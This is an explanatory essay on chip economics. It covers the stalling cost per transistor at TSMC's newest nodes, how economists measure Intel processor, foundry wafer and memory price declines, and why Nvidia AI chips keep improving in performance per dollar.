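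Patel and Ahmad estimated that a wafer on the main version of the 3 nm process would cost about 35% more than at 5 nm. In the best case, density rises by 56%, which cuts the cost of a transistor by about 13%. They call this the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years. But a typical chip is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits, and TSMC's memory cell on this process is the same size as at 5 nm. Density for the whole chip therefore rises by only about 30%, and the transistors cost 4% more. TSMC had designed a memory cell that was just 5% smaller for its first 3 nm process, but dropped it from the version most customers use because of low yields.

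This is one reason companies have begun to split processors into several smaller chips, called chiplets. They can put the logic on the newest node and leave the memory and analog parts on an older, cheaper one. Fred Chen, in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, plotted figures from public sources and found the same decline. The density gain was already less than a doubling at 5 nm and was even smaller at 3 nm.

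### What a 2 nm wafer costs

Two prices have been reported for TSMC's 2 nm wafers, neither attributed to a named buyer or a TSMC document. The higher is $30,000 or more, 50% above the price of a 3 nm wafer. PhoneArena traces the 50% increase to EE Times, but the EE Times article, which Design & Reuse reprints, attributes its information to unnamed "media reports". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which also carried a rumour of $45,000 for later nodes. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, warned that the source was unofficial and that prices vary by customer. PhoneArena also relays a lower report of $22,000 to $24,000, an increase of 10 to 20%.

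The following estimates use Epoch AI's middle prices for 5 nm and 3 nm, and both reports for 2 nm. Density starts from the AD104's 120 million transistors per square millimetre, rises by 30% at 3 nm, and then by 10% at 2 nm, close to the theoretical gain that forecasters have listed for that node:

| Node | Wafer price | Million transistors per mm² | Cost of a billion transistors if every chip works | If 80% of the area yields good chips |
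|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $17,500 | 120 | $2.06 | $2.58 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | 156 | $1.81 | $2.27 |
| 2 nm, lower report | $23,000 | 172 | $1.89 | $2.36 |
| 2 nm, higher report | $30,000 | 172 | $2.47 | $3.08 |

At Epoch AI's estimated wafer prices, a 3 nm transistor is 12% cheaper than a 5 nm one, because the price of a wafer rises by 14% rather than the 35% that Patel and Ahmad expected. TSMC's price increases on its older nodes may account for some of the difference. Epoch AI's estimates also span wide ranges, from $16,000 to $19,000 per wafer at 5 nm and from $17,000 to $22,000 at 3 nm. Even if the 12% figure is right, a cut of that size every three years would take 16 years to halve the cost of a transistor.

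At 2 nm, the cost per transistor rises by 4% based on the lower report and by 36% based on the higher one. It would fall only if density rose by more than 15% in the first case or more than 50% in the second.

Differences in yield can outweigh such small gains. The advantage of 3 nm disappears if 70% of its wafer area ends up in good chips, compared with 80% at 5 nm. The size of the chip matters even more. Suppose a 5 nm wafer has an average of one fatal defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random. About 75% of chips the size of the AD104 will work, and after the waste around the wafer's round edge, 62% of the silicon ends up in good chips. For an AI chip of 800 square millimetres, only 45% work and a third of the silicon ends up in good chips. A billion transistors then cost about $3.30 on the smaller chip and $6.30 on the larger one. Designers recover some of the loss by selling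 large chips with the faulty parts switched off.

That explains why the figures in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) are much higher. Bajarin, an industry analyst, models a large AI chip and estimates a cost of $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm, rising to about $11 at A16, the node TSMC plans after 2 nm. In this model, costs were nearly flat up to 3 nm and have now begun to climb. Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact amounts, and sells the full model to subscribers.

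The other unknown is TSMC's profit. Suppose it earns a gross margin of 50% on a $20,000 wafer at 3 nm and 60% on a $30,000 wafer at 2 nm (both margins are invented). Its cost per wafer would then rise from $10,000 to $12,000, and a transistor would cost 9% more to make but 36% more to buy. If new nodes still earn the lower margins that Scotten Jones described, TSMC's cost has risen by a larger percentage than its price.

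Bajarin's investment estimates indicate that higher profits are only part of the explanation. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16, partly because TSMC can reuse fewer of its old machines. Spread over five years of full production, the cost per wafer rises by roughly 80%, from $5,300 at 5 nm to about $9,700 at 2 nm, while density rises by only 43%. TSMC's equipment cost per transistor has therefore risen by about a quarter, so any increase in the price per transistor at 2 nm probably reflects higher production costs.

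### Prices for 2027

Buyers expect to pay more in 2027 for the same transistors on the same node. In July, Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise its base prices on advanced nodes by 5 to 10% in 2027, and to charge another 10 to 15% for capacity beyond what a customer had ordered. By November, Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of price increases, which, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), are expected to take effect in the first quarter.

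Demand for AI chips has given TSMC and Samsung the power to raise foundry prices, according to Wang (2026), *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, hopes to benefit by charging less than TSMC. It intends to charge around $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer when it starts selling in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*).

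If Rapidus's chips are as dense as TSMC's and yield as well, a billion transistors would cost $1.64 before accounting for faulty chips, 9% less than at 3 nm. If 80% of the area of a $30,000 TSMC wafer is good, Rapidus would still be cheaper per working transistor as long as more than 53% of its own wafer area was good. But the announced price is weak evidence of what a 2 nm transistor costs to make, because Rapidus has not yet made chips in volume and a new entrant may sell below cost to win its first customers.

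## Do the prices of processors and memory show the same slowdown?

The prices of processors, foundry wafers and memory all began to fall more slowly at some point between 2004 and 2012. This supports the view that the fall in the cost of a transistor slowed too, but prices are a rougher guide than Intel's cost charts. Part of the change in prices came from profit margins, and economists' estimates of how fast processor prices fell from 2009 to 2013 range from 6% to 42% a year.

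### How to price a product that keeps changing

Economists use prices because chipmakers keep their costs secret. Intel has published list prices for its processors since the mid-1990s, and Flamm collected them for two decades. But these prices don't directly show whether processors got cheaper, because each year's models are better than the last.

Statistical agencies usually track the price of each model from month to month and average the changes across models. The result, called a matched-model index, doesn't directly compare an old model with its replacement. It still captures most of the improvement if the seller cuts the old model's price when a better one arrives, since the cut reflects how much buyers value the improvement, but it misses the improvement if the seller leaves the old price unchanged.

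Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give an example. Intel introduced the i5-6400 processor at $182 in 2015 and its replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price in early 2017. The new chip ran at 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7, with the same number of cores, on-chip memory and power rating. If neither price changes while the chip is on sale, a matched-model index shows no change. But the buyer gets 11% more clock cycles for the same money, which is equivalent to a price cut of 10%, or about 7% a year. Measured by the chips' top speed in short bursts (3.3 and 3.5 GHz), the equivalent cut is only 6%.

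The other method, called a hedonic index, estimates what buyers pay for each feature. In its simplest form, an economist takes the prices of all the chips on sale in two neighbouring years and fits the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

Here b measures how steeply the price rises with performance, and d is the change in price that performance does not explain. The price of a chip of constant quality changes by a factor of e^d, so a d of −0.11 means a fall of about 10%. Economists can add terms for other features, such as the number of cores, and the estimate of d may change a great deal depending on which they include.

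### Processor prices before and after 2004

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiled its official processor index from matched models, probably taken from Intel's price list. Flamm calculates these average changes:

| Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 50% | 1.0 years |
| 1999–2004 | 49% | 1.0 years |
| 2005–2007 | 38% | 1.5 years |
| 2007–2011 | 11% | 6.1 years |
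| 2011–2015 | 3% | 23 years |

The bureau stopped publishing the index in spring 2015, apparently to protect confidential data.

Flamm also built indexes of his own for Intel's desktop processors. He used list prices and, for late 2001 to late 2010, the lowest prices that a selection of American online shops advertised. These are the average falls per year:

| Period | List prices, regression | List prices, matched models | Shop prices, regression | Official index |
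|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2001 – Apr 2004 | 49.6% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 47.1% |
| Apr 2004 – Jan 2006 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 4.6% | 25.2% |
| Jan 2006 – Jan 2009 | 35.4% | 31.5% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Jan 2009 – Nov 2010 | 13.3% | 6.2% | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| Nov 2010 – Jul 2014 | 3.5% | 2.3% | – | 4.2% |

Prices fell fastest before 2004 in all four columns, and slowest after 2010 in the three that cover those years. The pause from 2004 to 2006 began when Intel's Pentium 4 reached the limit of its clock rate. Prices fell quickly again after mid-2006, when Intel responded to competition from AMD by replacing the Pentium 4 with a new design, the Core 2 Duo. Transistor costs do not explain this pattern, because they fell throughout the pause.

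The fall in the official price index slowed sharply after 2007, at the same time as the fall in Intel's transistor costs. But Flamm's regression index kept falling by 35% a year until January 2009, so the matching dates may be partly coincidence.

### Intel's frozen price list

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argues that the slowdown in the official index is mostly an illusion. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20% of later ones. Either Intel had stopped cutting prices, or it was giving large customers growing discounts that did not appear on the list. A matched-model index is inaccurate in either case.

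To avoid the problem, Byrne and colleagues used only each model's first four quarterly prices and measured its quality by its score on the SPEC benchmarks. By this method, prices fell by about 42% a year from 2000 to 2004, 46% from 2004 to 2009 and 42% from 2009 to 2013. The official index fell by 6% a year in the last period.

Their simplest argument, which needs no regression, is that Intel would have had to charge more for each faster generation if processors of constant quality had stopped getting cheaper. Instead, the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing. The average would also fall if Intel introduced more cheap models, so it does not measure the price of a given kind of chip. But it is good evidence that the official index understated the decline.

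In an early draft, Byrne and colleagues suggested that list prices stopped tracking real ones after 2006. Flamm tested this with 1,580 monthly shop prices for 163 models from 2000 to 2010. If Intel had begun to give larger hidden discounts on ageing chips after 2006, and shops had passed them on, shop prices should have started to fall faster relative to list prices as a chip aged. Shop prices did fall relative to list prices, by about 0.6% for each month of a chip's age, but the rate did not change detectably after 2006. At the 95% confidence level, the estimate rules out extra discounts of more than about 3% a year.

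The test is limited because its shop prices end in 2010, just before Intel's list prices almost stopped changing. The boxed processors that shops sell also make up only about a fifth of Intel's volume, and large computer makers negotiate their own terms. According to a complaint by the US financial regulator, Intel's unreported rebates to Dell had reached about three quarters of Dell's operating income by 2006. Flamm's result therefore makes a general break in 2006 unlikely, but it cannot exclude one after 2010 or one confined to the largest buyers.

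### One benchmark score or many features

Hidden discounts turn out to matter less than the choice of a single benchmark. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, reconstructed the regression for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, keeping the restriction to early prices, and then added other measures of quality. These are the results for 2009 to 2013:

| Measures of quality in the regression | Fall in price per year | Variation in price explained |
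|---|---|---|
| SPEC score for one task at a time | 45% | 65% |
| SPEC score for many tasks at once | 30% | 84% |
| Both scores and seven chip features | 9% | 96% |

The single-task score leaves out much of what buyers pay for. Three Intel processors with two, four and eight cores have single-task scores of 73, 71 and 72, but list at $117, $339 and $999. Their scores for running many tasks at once are 132, 183 and 328, which follow the prices much more closely.

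The single-task score produces such a large decline because its coefficient in the fitted equation, b, is high. In Sawyer and So's version, b is about 2.9, so a chip that scores 10% higher costs 32% more (1.1^2.9 = 1.32). Few buyers would pay that much for speed alone, but Intel's faster chips tend to have more cores and memory as well, which raises the coefficient. If next year's chips score 20% higher at the same prices, the equation implies that each would have cost 1.7 times as much this year (1.2^2.9), so the measured price falls by 41%. For a buyer who wanted only the speed, the 20% gain is equivalent to a price fall of 17%.

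Even on this measure the decline was slowing. Sawyer and So's year-by-year coefficients imply falls of 44%, 66%, 38% and 23%, so the average of 45% depends heavily on the one year with a 66% fall.

They also ran the regression with every possible combination of the nine measures, 512 in all. The average result was a fall of 14% a year, and using the single-task score alone gave the largest fall. Byrne and colleagues had also found declines of 12 to 14% when they included more features, but rejected those results.

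Byrne and colleagues point out that after 2004 Intel improved performance through better design while clock rates stayed flat. A regression on clock rates and similar specifications misses improvements that leave those specifications unchanged, so it understates the fall in price. A benchmark captures these improvements because it measures how well the chip performs for its user.

Flamm replies that a chip's features affect both its production cost and its value to buyers, and a benchmark score captures at best the value to buyers. He simulated a market in which every chip became $10 cheaper and buyers cared only about speed. A regression on speed alone put the fall at $75. Because he designed the market to show this bias, the simulation proves that the error is possible but not that it is that large in Intel's case.

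Flamm also found that a handful of features, together with a label for each of Intel's chip designs, explains about 99% of the variation in SPEC scores, so he concludes that the scores add almost nothing. But the label causes a problem for his price index, because the regression gives each new design its own price level. If a new design is faster at the same price, the regression attributes the improvement to the label rather than to a fall in price. The index then falls only if Intel also cuts the price of its older chips. Once Intel stopped doing that, Flamm's index was bound to almost stop falling, as a matched-model index would. His 3.5% a year is therefore probably too low, and 42% is too high.

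### A decline of about 10% a year

The best estimates for processors lie between these two. In January 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to adjust desktop processor prices for quality with a regression that always includes PassMark, a benchmark that reflects the work of all a chip's cores. A statistical procedure chooses the other features anew each quarter. Sawyer and So applied two versions of this method to the period from early 2009 to the third quarter of 2017 and found that prices fell by 10.7% and 11.0% a year.

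Most of that fall came early. In the first version, the index drops from 100 to 55.8 in the two years to early 2011, or by 25% a year. It then takes six and a half years to reach 38.2, a fall of 5.7% a year. The slowdown therefore remains after correcting for Intel's static prices. But prices were already falling more slowly before it than in the late 1990s, and after it they still fell faster than the old official index showed.

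A cruder comparison gives much the same result. Adams and Sawyer report that the average PassMark score of Intel processors on sale for $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 at the end of 2019. That is an increase of 11.5% a year, so a unit of performance became about 10% cheaper each year. At that rate, its price halves every six and a half years. The figure for processors between $300 and $399 is almost the same.

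Estimates for individual quarters are much less certain, because there are few chips to compare. Adams and Sawyer simulated a large market for late 2017 in which the official method showed a quarterly price fall of 1.6%. When they drew samples as small as the real one, the typical error was 1.1 percentage points.

Computer prices also fit a slowdown. According to Flamm, the official indexes for desktop and laptop computers fell by as much as 40% a year in the late 1990s, but mostly by 10 to 20% a year in the years before he wrote. Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that if processors were getting cheaper as fast as ever, computers should have been too, as Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* reports. They suspected that the computer indexes also had measurement problems. That is possible, but buyers also behaved as though progress had slowed.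 In 2016 Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four.

### Intel's margins

A processor can stop getting cheaper while its transistors continue to. Intel's own charts show the cost of a transistor falling by 13 to 19% a year between 2010 and 2014, while the official processor index fell by about 4%. If cost fell by 14% and price by 4%, the ratio of price to cost rose by

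0.96 / 0.86 = 1.12

or 12% a year. Some of that increase was real. Flamm dates a determined effort by Intel to raise its profit margins to about 2010, partly through higher average selling prices. AMD had by then become a much weaker competitor, and Intel had settled AMD's antitrust suit the year before.

Part of the gap arose because Intel used extra transistors to add graphics processors to many of its chips during these years. This saved some buyers the cost of a separate graphics card, but the SPEC scores do not reflect it. Buyers of desktop processors did not pay more for it either, since in Sawyer and So's full regression a chip with built-in graphics was slightly cheaper than an otherwise similar one. The official index also missed improvements that arrived with new models. With the bureau's later method, which puts the fall after early 2011 at nearly 6% a year, the ratio of price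 to cost needs to rise by only about 9 or 10% a year.

This makes processor prices poor evidence of how long transistor costs took to halve. They are consistent with Intel's slower cost decline after 2007, but by the 2010s they were falling more slowly than the costs in either of Intel's two charts.

### Foundry wafers up to 2010

Foundries compete for outside customers, so their prices should follow costs more closely than Intel's did. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, used records of individual transactions to build a price index for finished wafers. Flamm reproduces the annual changes:

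| Year | Change in wafer price |
|---|---|
| 2005 | −16.1% |
| 2006 | −10.9% |
| 2007 | −11.8% |
| 2008 | −12.2% |
| 2009 | −8.5% |
| 2010 | −8.1% |

Prices halved over the six years, and the yearly rate of decline also fell by half. But the index compares wafers of the same diameter and node, so it mainly measures how a given technology gets cheaper with age. It leaves out the extra transistors per wafer that customers got by moving to a denser node, so the cost of a transistor could have fallen faster than the index.

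Competition accounts for some of the decline. Chinese foundries charged 17% less on average than Taiwanese ones for wafers with the same technical specifications, and the gap was widest when a technology was new. The three economists reasoned that a price difference that lasts for years reflects differences in quality or service, while one that disappears was a discount to win customers. Buyers who switched suppliers saved money without any improvement in manufacturing, and counting their savings made the index fall almost one percentage point a year faster than a standard matched-model index.

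The index stops before the 28 nm node, after which reported wafer prices suggest a much slower fall in the cost of a transistor.

### Memory

A bit of memory is easier to price than a processor, because buyers mostly care about capacity. Besides DRAM, the main kind is flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers and keeps it when the power goes off. Flamm gives average yearly changes in Korean export prices for both, and in a Japanese index that mixes the two:

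| Period | DRAM, Korea | Flash, Korea | Mostly DRAM and flash, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | −28.9% | −31.3% | −24.0% |
| 2005–2011 | −37.9% | −26.9% | −28.8% |
| 2011–2016 | +2.3% | −12.7% | −13.6% |

The flash and Japanese figures in the first row begin in 2001. None of the three series shows a marked slowdown until after 2011, about four years after Intel's costs began to fall more slowly. DRAM prices fell faster between 2005 and 2011 than they had before.

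Memory makers did face technical limits. Micron regularly told investors that growth from better technology was slowing because of "scaling limits" in DRAM. It no longer planned to invest in flash nodes beyond 16 nm, because it could make bits more cheaply by stacking memory cells with its existing processes than by shrinking the cells further. Stacking helps explain why flash continued to get cheaper when DRAM did not. It also means that the price per bit of flash no longer measures the benefit of smaller transistors.

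But five years of flat DRAM prices do not prove that costs stopped falling. If the cost of a bit had still fallen by 20% a year, after five years it would have been a third of what it was. The price rose by 12% over the same period, so the ratio of price to cost would have grown 3.4-fold. Memory prices do move that much, as Moore's example of an 80% fall in one year shows. With only three large suppliers left, DRAM makers could also keep prices up more easily.

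Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 against using chip prices to measure technical progress "even over moderately long periods". Two of them, however, later used processor prices to argue that innovation had continued at its old pace.

The surge in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 is another case where price and cost diverged. If the cost of making a bit had risen as fast as its price, memory makers would not have earned the profits that reportedly led TSMC to look for ways to charge more. A shortage like this can raise memory prices for several years without raising the cost of making its transistors, and prices can then collapse without any advance in manufacturing.

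## Why does computing for AI still get cheaper so quickly?

The cost of a transistor has hardly changed since 2020, but a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much computing as at the start of 2023. This is mostly because each transistor does more computing.

Nvidia's leading AI chips provided 37 times as much computing per dollar in 2025 as in 2016. Buyers got about 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar, and each transistor did about 15 times as much of the arithmetic that AI needs. Several of the changes that increased the arithmetic per transistor can happen only once.

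### A doubling every 1.7 years

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still showed this rate in November 2026.

The estimate covers 24 chips. Most of the spending went on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images and now do most of the world's AI computing. For each quarter Epoch AI calculates

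performance per dollar = Σ (speed × number width × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Speed is the peak number of operations per second on the maker's specification sheet. Multiplying it by the width of the numbers in bits puts different formats on the same scale. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The price is what buyers paid for the chip or its module, excluding the rest of the server. Both sums include units sold, so each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it.

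These averages follow from Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Blackwell is the generation of chips that Nvidia began selling in late 2024, and the H100 is its main chip from the generation before:

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
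| Late 2025 | 79% | 2.33 |

Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 because most of the money was spent on the H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Performance per dollar then more than doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. It rose by only 2% in the last quarter of 2025, when that move was almost complete.

The series therefore covers little more than one change of generation, and its growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI fits a trend through all 12 quarters, while comparing only the first and last gives growth of 40% a year, or a doubling every two years.

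### From the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison supports the faster figure. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016. Epoch AI estimates that its performance is roughly 200 times as high, so each dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is also an increase of 49% a year.

The factor of 200 compares the GB300's 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers with the 18.7 trillion that the slower of two P100 versions could do on 16-bit numbers:

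(15,000 × 4) / (18.7 × 16) = 200

To see where it comes from, it helps to follow one format through the generations. The chip sizes below are from Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) and a conference talk by Tirumala and Wong (2024), and the speeds are from Epoch AI:

| Chip | Transistors | Silicon area | Million transistors per mm² | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | The same, per billion transistors |
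|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 25 | 19 | 1.2 |
| V100 (2017) | 21 billion | 815 mm² | 26 | 120 | 5.7 |
| A100 (2020) | 54 billion | 826 mm² | 65 | 310 | 5.7 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 | 990 | 12.4 |
| GB300 (2025) | 208 billion | 1,600 mm² | 130 | 2,500 | 12.0 |

The number of transistors rose 13.6-fold, because density rose 5.2-fold and silicon area 2.6-fold. The 16-bit speed per transistor rose nearly tenfold, almost all of it in two jumps, at the V100 and the H100. Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so the GB300 should be four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. It is six times as fast, which adds a factor of 1.5. Together these give

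13.6 × 9.8 × 1.5 = 200

Work that cannot use the new circuits has gained far less. The GB300 is about 8.6 times as fast as the P100 on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but it costs 5.5 times as much. Its performance per dollar is therefore only 1.6 times as high after nine years, a gain of 5% a year.

### Units that multiply whole matrices

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and adding up the results. The P100 did this with general-purpose arithmetic units that handled one or two multiplications at a time. The V100 added matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Each one multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds a third in a single step, performing 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

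Doing many operations with one instruction saves energy as well as time. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) gives figures for an older manufacturing process. Fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. A matrix instruction has the same overhead, but its arithmetic takes 110 picojoules. If it carries out 64 multiplications and additions, each pair takes 2.2 picojoules including overhead, compared with 31.5 when every pair needs its own instruction.

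The V100 is close to a natural experiment in chip design, because its transistors were packed hardly any more densely than the P100's. It also had the same 300-watt limit as the faster version of the P100, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia’s Tesla Volta GPU Is The Beast Of The Datacenter*. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) reports that ordinary 32-bit speed rose 1.5-fold, in line with the larger chip, but peak speed for running neural networks rose sixfold. Nearly all of the difference between those two gains came from the matrix units.

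Nvidia can't repeat this saving, because the overhead has already fallen from 20 times the useful work to about a quarter of it. Removing the rest would cut the energy of a matrix instruction by only a fifth. Later matrix units work on larger grids, which probably helped the H100 double its speed per transistor. The GB300 is no faster per transistor than the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Shorter numbers

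The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their width in bits, so shorter numbers let a designer fit more multipliers on a chip. They also take up less memory. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors unusually well. Nvidia's AI chips moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones with the P100, and later to 8-bit and 4-bit ones.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. To limit the rounding errors this causes, Nvidia's format gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of what 8-bit numbers achieve. Halving the length again would leave 2-bit numbers, which can take only four values, and the only halving left after that is to 1 bit.

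Epoch AI's measure counts a shorter number format as a gain only if each halving in length more than doubles speed. A buyer's gain since 2016 therefore depends on the number format the model needs. Measured in plain operations per dollar, the gain is 24-fold for a model that needs 16 bits throughout and nearly 150-fold for one that could move from 16 bits to 4.

Nvidia's headline figure includes that benefit. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that the company's chips improved 1,000-fold in the eight years to 2024. It compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on the B200, an early Blackwell chip. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these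 two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, before allowing for the newer chip's higher price.

Dally, who is Nvidia's chief scientist, divides up a longer period. He attributes a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years to these causes:

| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32-fold |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5-fold |
| Better manufacturing | 3-fold |
| Sparsity | 2-fold |
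| Larger chips | 2-fold |

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports the 2023 version of Dally's list, which attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the 1,000-fold gain to manufacturing. This probably understates what new manufacturing nodes contributed. Better manufacturing and larger chips together account for a factor of six in Dally's list, but the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chips rose about 29-fold, from 7.1 billion to 208 billion. Nvidia needed many of those transistors to build the matrix units, which Dally counts separately.

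### Larger chips and more power

The V100, at about 815 square millimetres, was nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Blackwell gets past this limit by joining two pieces of silicon of that size so that they work as one chip. Nvidia can add more pieces, but each one uses more of a wafer. This makes the chip faster, but it doesn't make computing cheaper unless the chip's price rises proportionally less than the amount of silicon in it.

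The slower P100 used 250 watts and the GB300 uses up to 1,400. The GB300 gives off roughly twice as much heat per square millimetre, and Nvidia sells it in liquid-cooled racks. The extra power lets the chip run more of its transistors at full speed instead of leaving them as dark silicon, so it should not be multiplied by the other factors as a separate gain. Nvidia could raise power again, but the chip would need more electricity and cooling. Electricity has hardly affected the trend so far, because power rose 5.6-fold while the price rose 5.5-fold, so a dollar's worth of chip uses about as much power as before.

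Nvidia has also taken chip space from circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for the 64-bit numbers that scientific programs often use. The peak 64-bit speed of its best chips has fallen since the H100. This saving is also limited, because a designer can remove those circuits only once.

Opinions differ on how much improvement is left. Dally expects a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gives no date. If all of that gain reached buyers as lower prices, it would sustain growth of 49% a year for just under six years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues doubt that recent rates can continue, because those rates depended on short-term measures such as shorter numbers and joined chips (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). The latest generation supports their doubts, since 16-bit speed per transistor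 did not improve between the H100 and the GB300.

### Why earlier estimates were slower

Until recently, the usual estimate was that computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. That figure came from a 2022 Epoch AI study of GPU prices, and Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still used it. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same rate for GPUs in general and a doubling every 2.1 years for those used in AI, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9 years.

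Del Sozzo and colleagues, who include Flamm, studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They found that 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 41% a year and 32-bit speed per dollar by 31%:

| Estimate | Chips | Speed measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | GPUs in general | 32-bit, ordinary units | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips | 32-bit, ordinary units | 39% | 2.1 years |
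| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 32-bit, matrix units from 2020 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit, matrix units from 2017 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, latest | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Speed × number width | 49% | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's older estimates leave out the largest source of improvement, the move to 16-bit matrix units. They track 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units and count that move as a separate gain of about tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledged at the time that this was unfair to specialised chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both kinds of unit into one series because the two compete for the same space on a chip. That is the better choice for AI, since a buyer training a neural network will use whichever unit is faster.

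The two newest estimates are closer than they look. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% is within Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66%. They do not adjust for inflation, and without that adjustment Epoch AI's figure is 45%. They also count every model equally, regardless of how many Nvidia sold, and include years before matrix units existed. Their estimate is weaker because they had to leave out about a third of Nvidia's best chips, for which the company rarely publishes prices.

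Together, the estimates support a long-run doubling time of about two years for AI arithmetic. The 1.7-year figure may be right for recent purchases, but three years of data are too few to establish that the trend has sped up.

### Peak speed and memory

All these figures use peak speeds, which real programs never reach. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that training AI models usually achieves 20 to 70% of the peak. This affects the trend only if the share changes, and a new kind of circuit can change it a great deal. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* reports Nvidia's own test on ResNet-50, a network that recognises images. The V100 trained the network 2.4 times as fast as the P100 and ran it 3.7 times as fast, although its advertised peak speed was 12 times as high for training and six times as high for running.

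A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. The P100 could read 732 gigabytes a second and the GB300 can read 8,000, an 11-fold increase. Bandwidth per dollar only doubled in those nine years, growing 8% a year, which matches the long-run trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. To use its full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 has to perform about 310 operations on each byte it reads, up from 26 for the P100.

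Training usually reuses each number many times, so it can come closer to the chip's peak performance. Producing text for a single user depends much more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the whole model for every word or part of a word and does only about one operation per byte. Companies reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so each reading of the model serves all of them. Using shorter numbers also helps. With 4.5 bits per number instead of 16, the GB300 can read about seven times as many numbers per dollar as the P100, which is a better measure of progress for work limited by memory than the 37-fold gain in peak performance.

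### What Nvidia charges

Manufacturing the silicon accounts for only a small part of an AI chip's price. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, or roughly $200 per billion transistors. At $6.30 per billion, the earlier estimate for a large chip on the 5 nm node, the silicon would cost about $1,300, or 3% of the price. The rest covers memory, packaging, testing, development and Nvidia's profit. If the cost of a transistor rose by 36%, Nvidia could cover the increase by raising the chip's price by about 1%.

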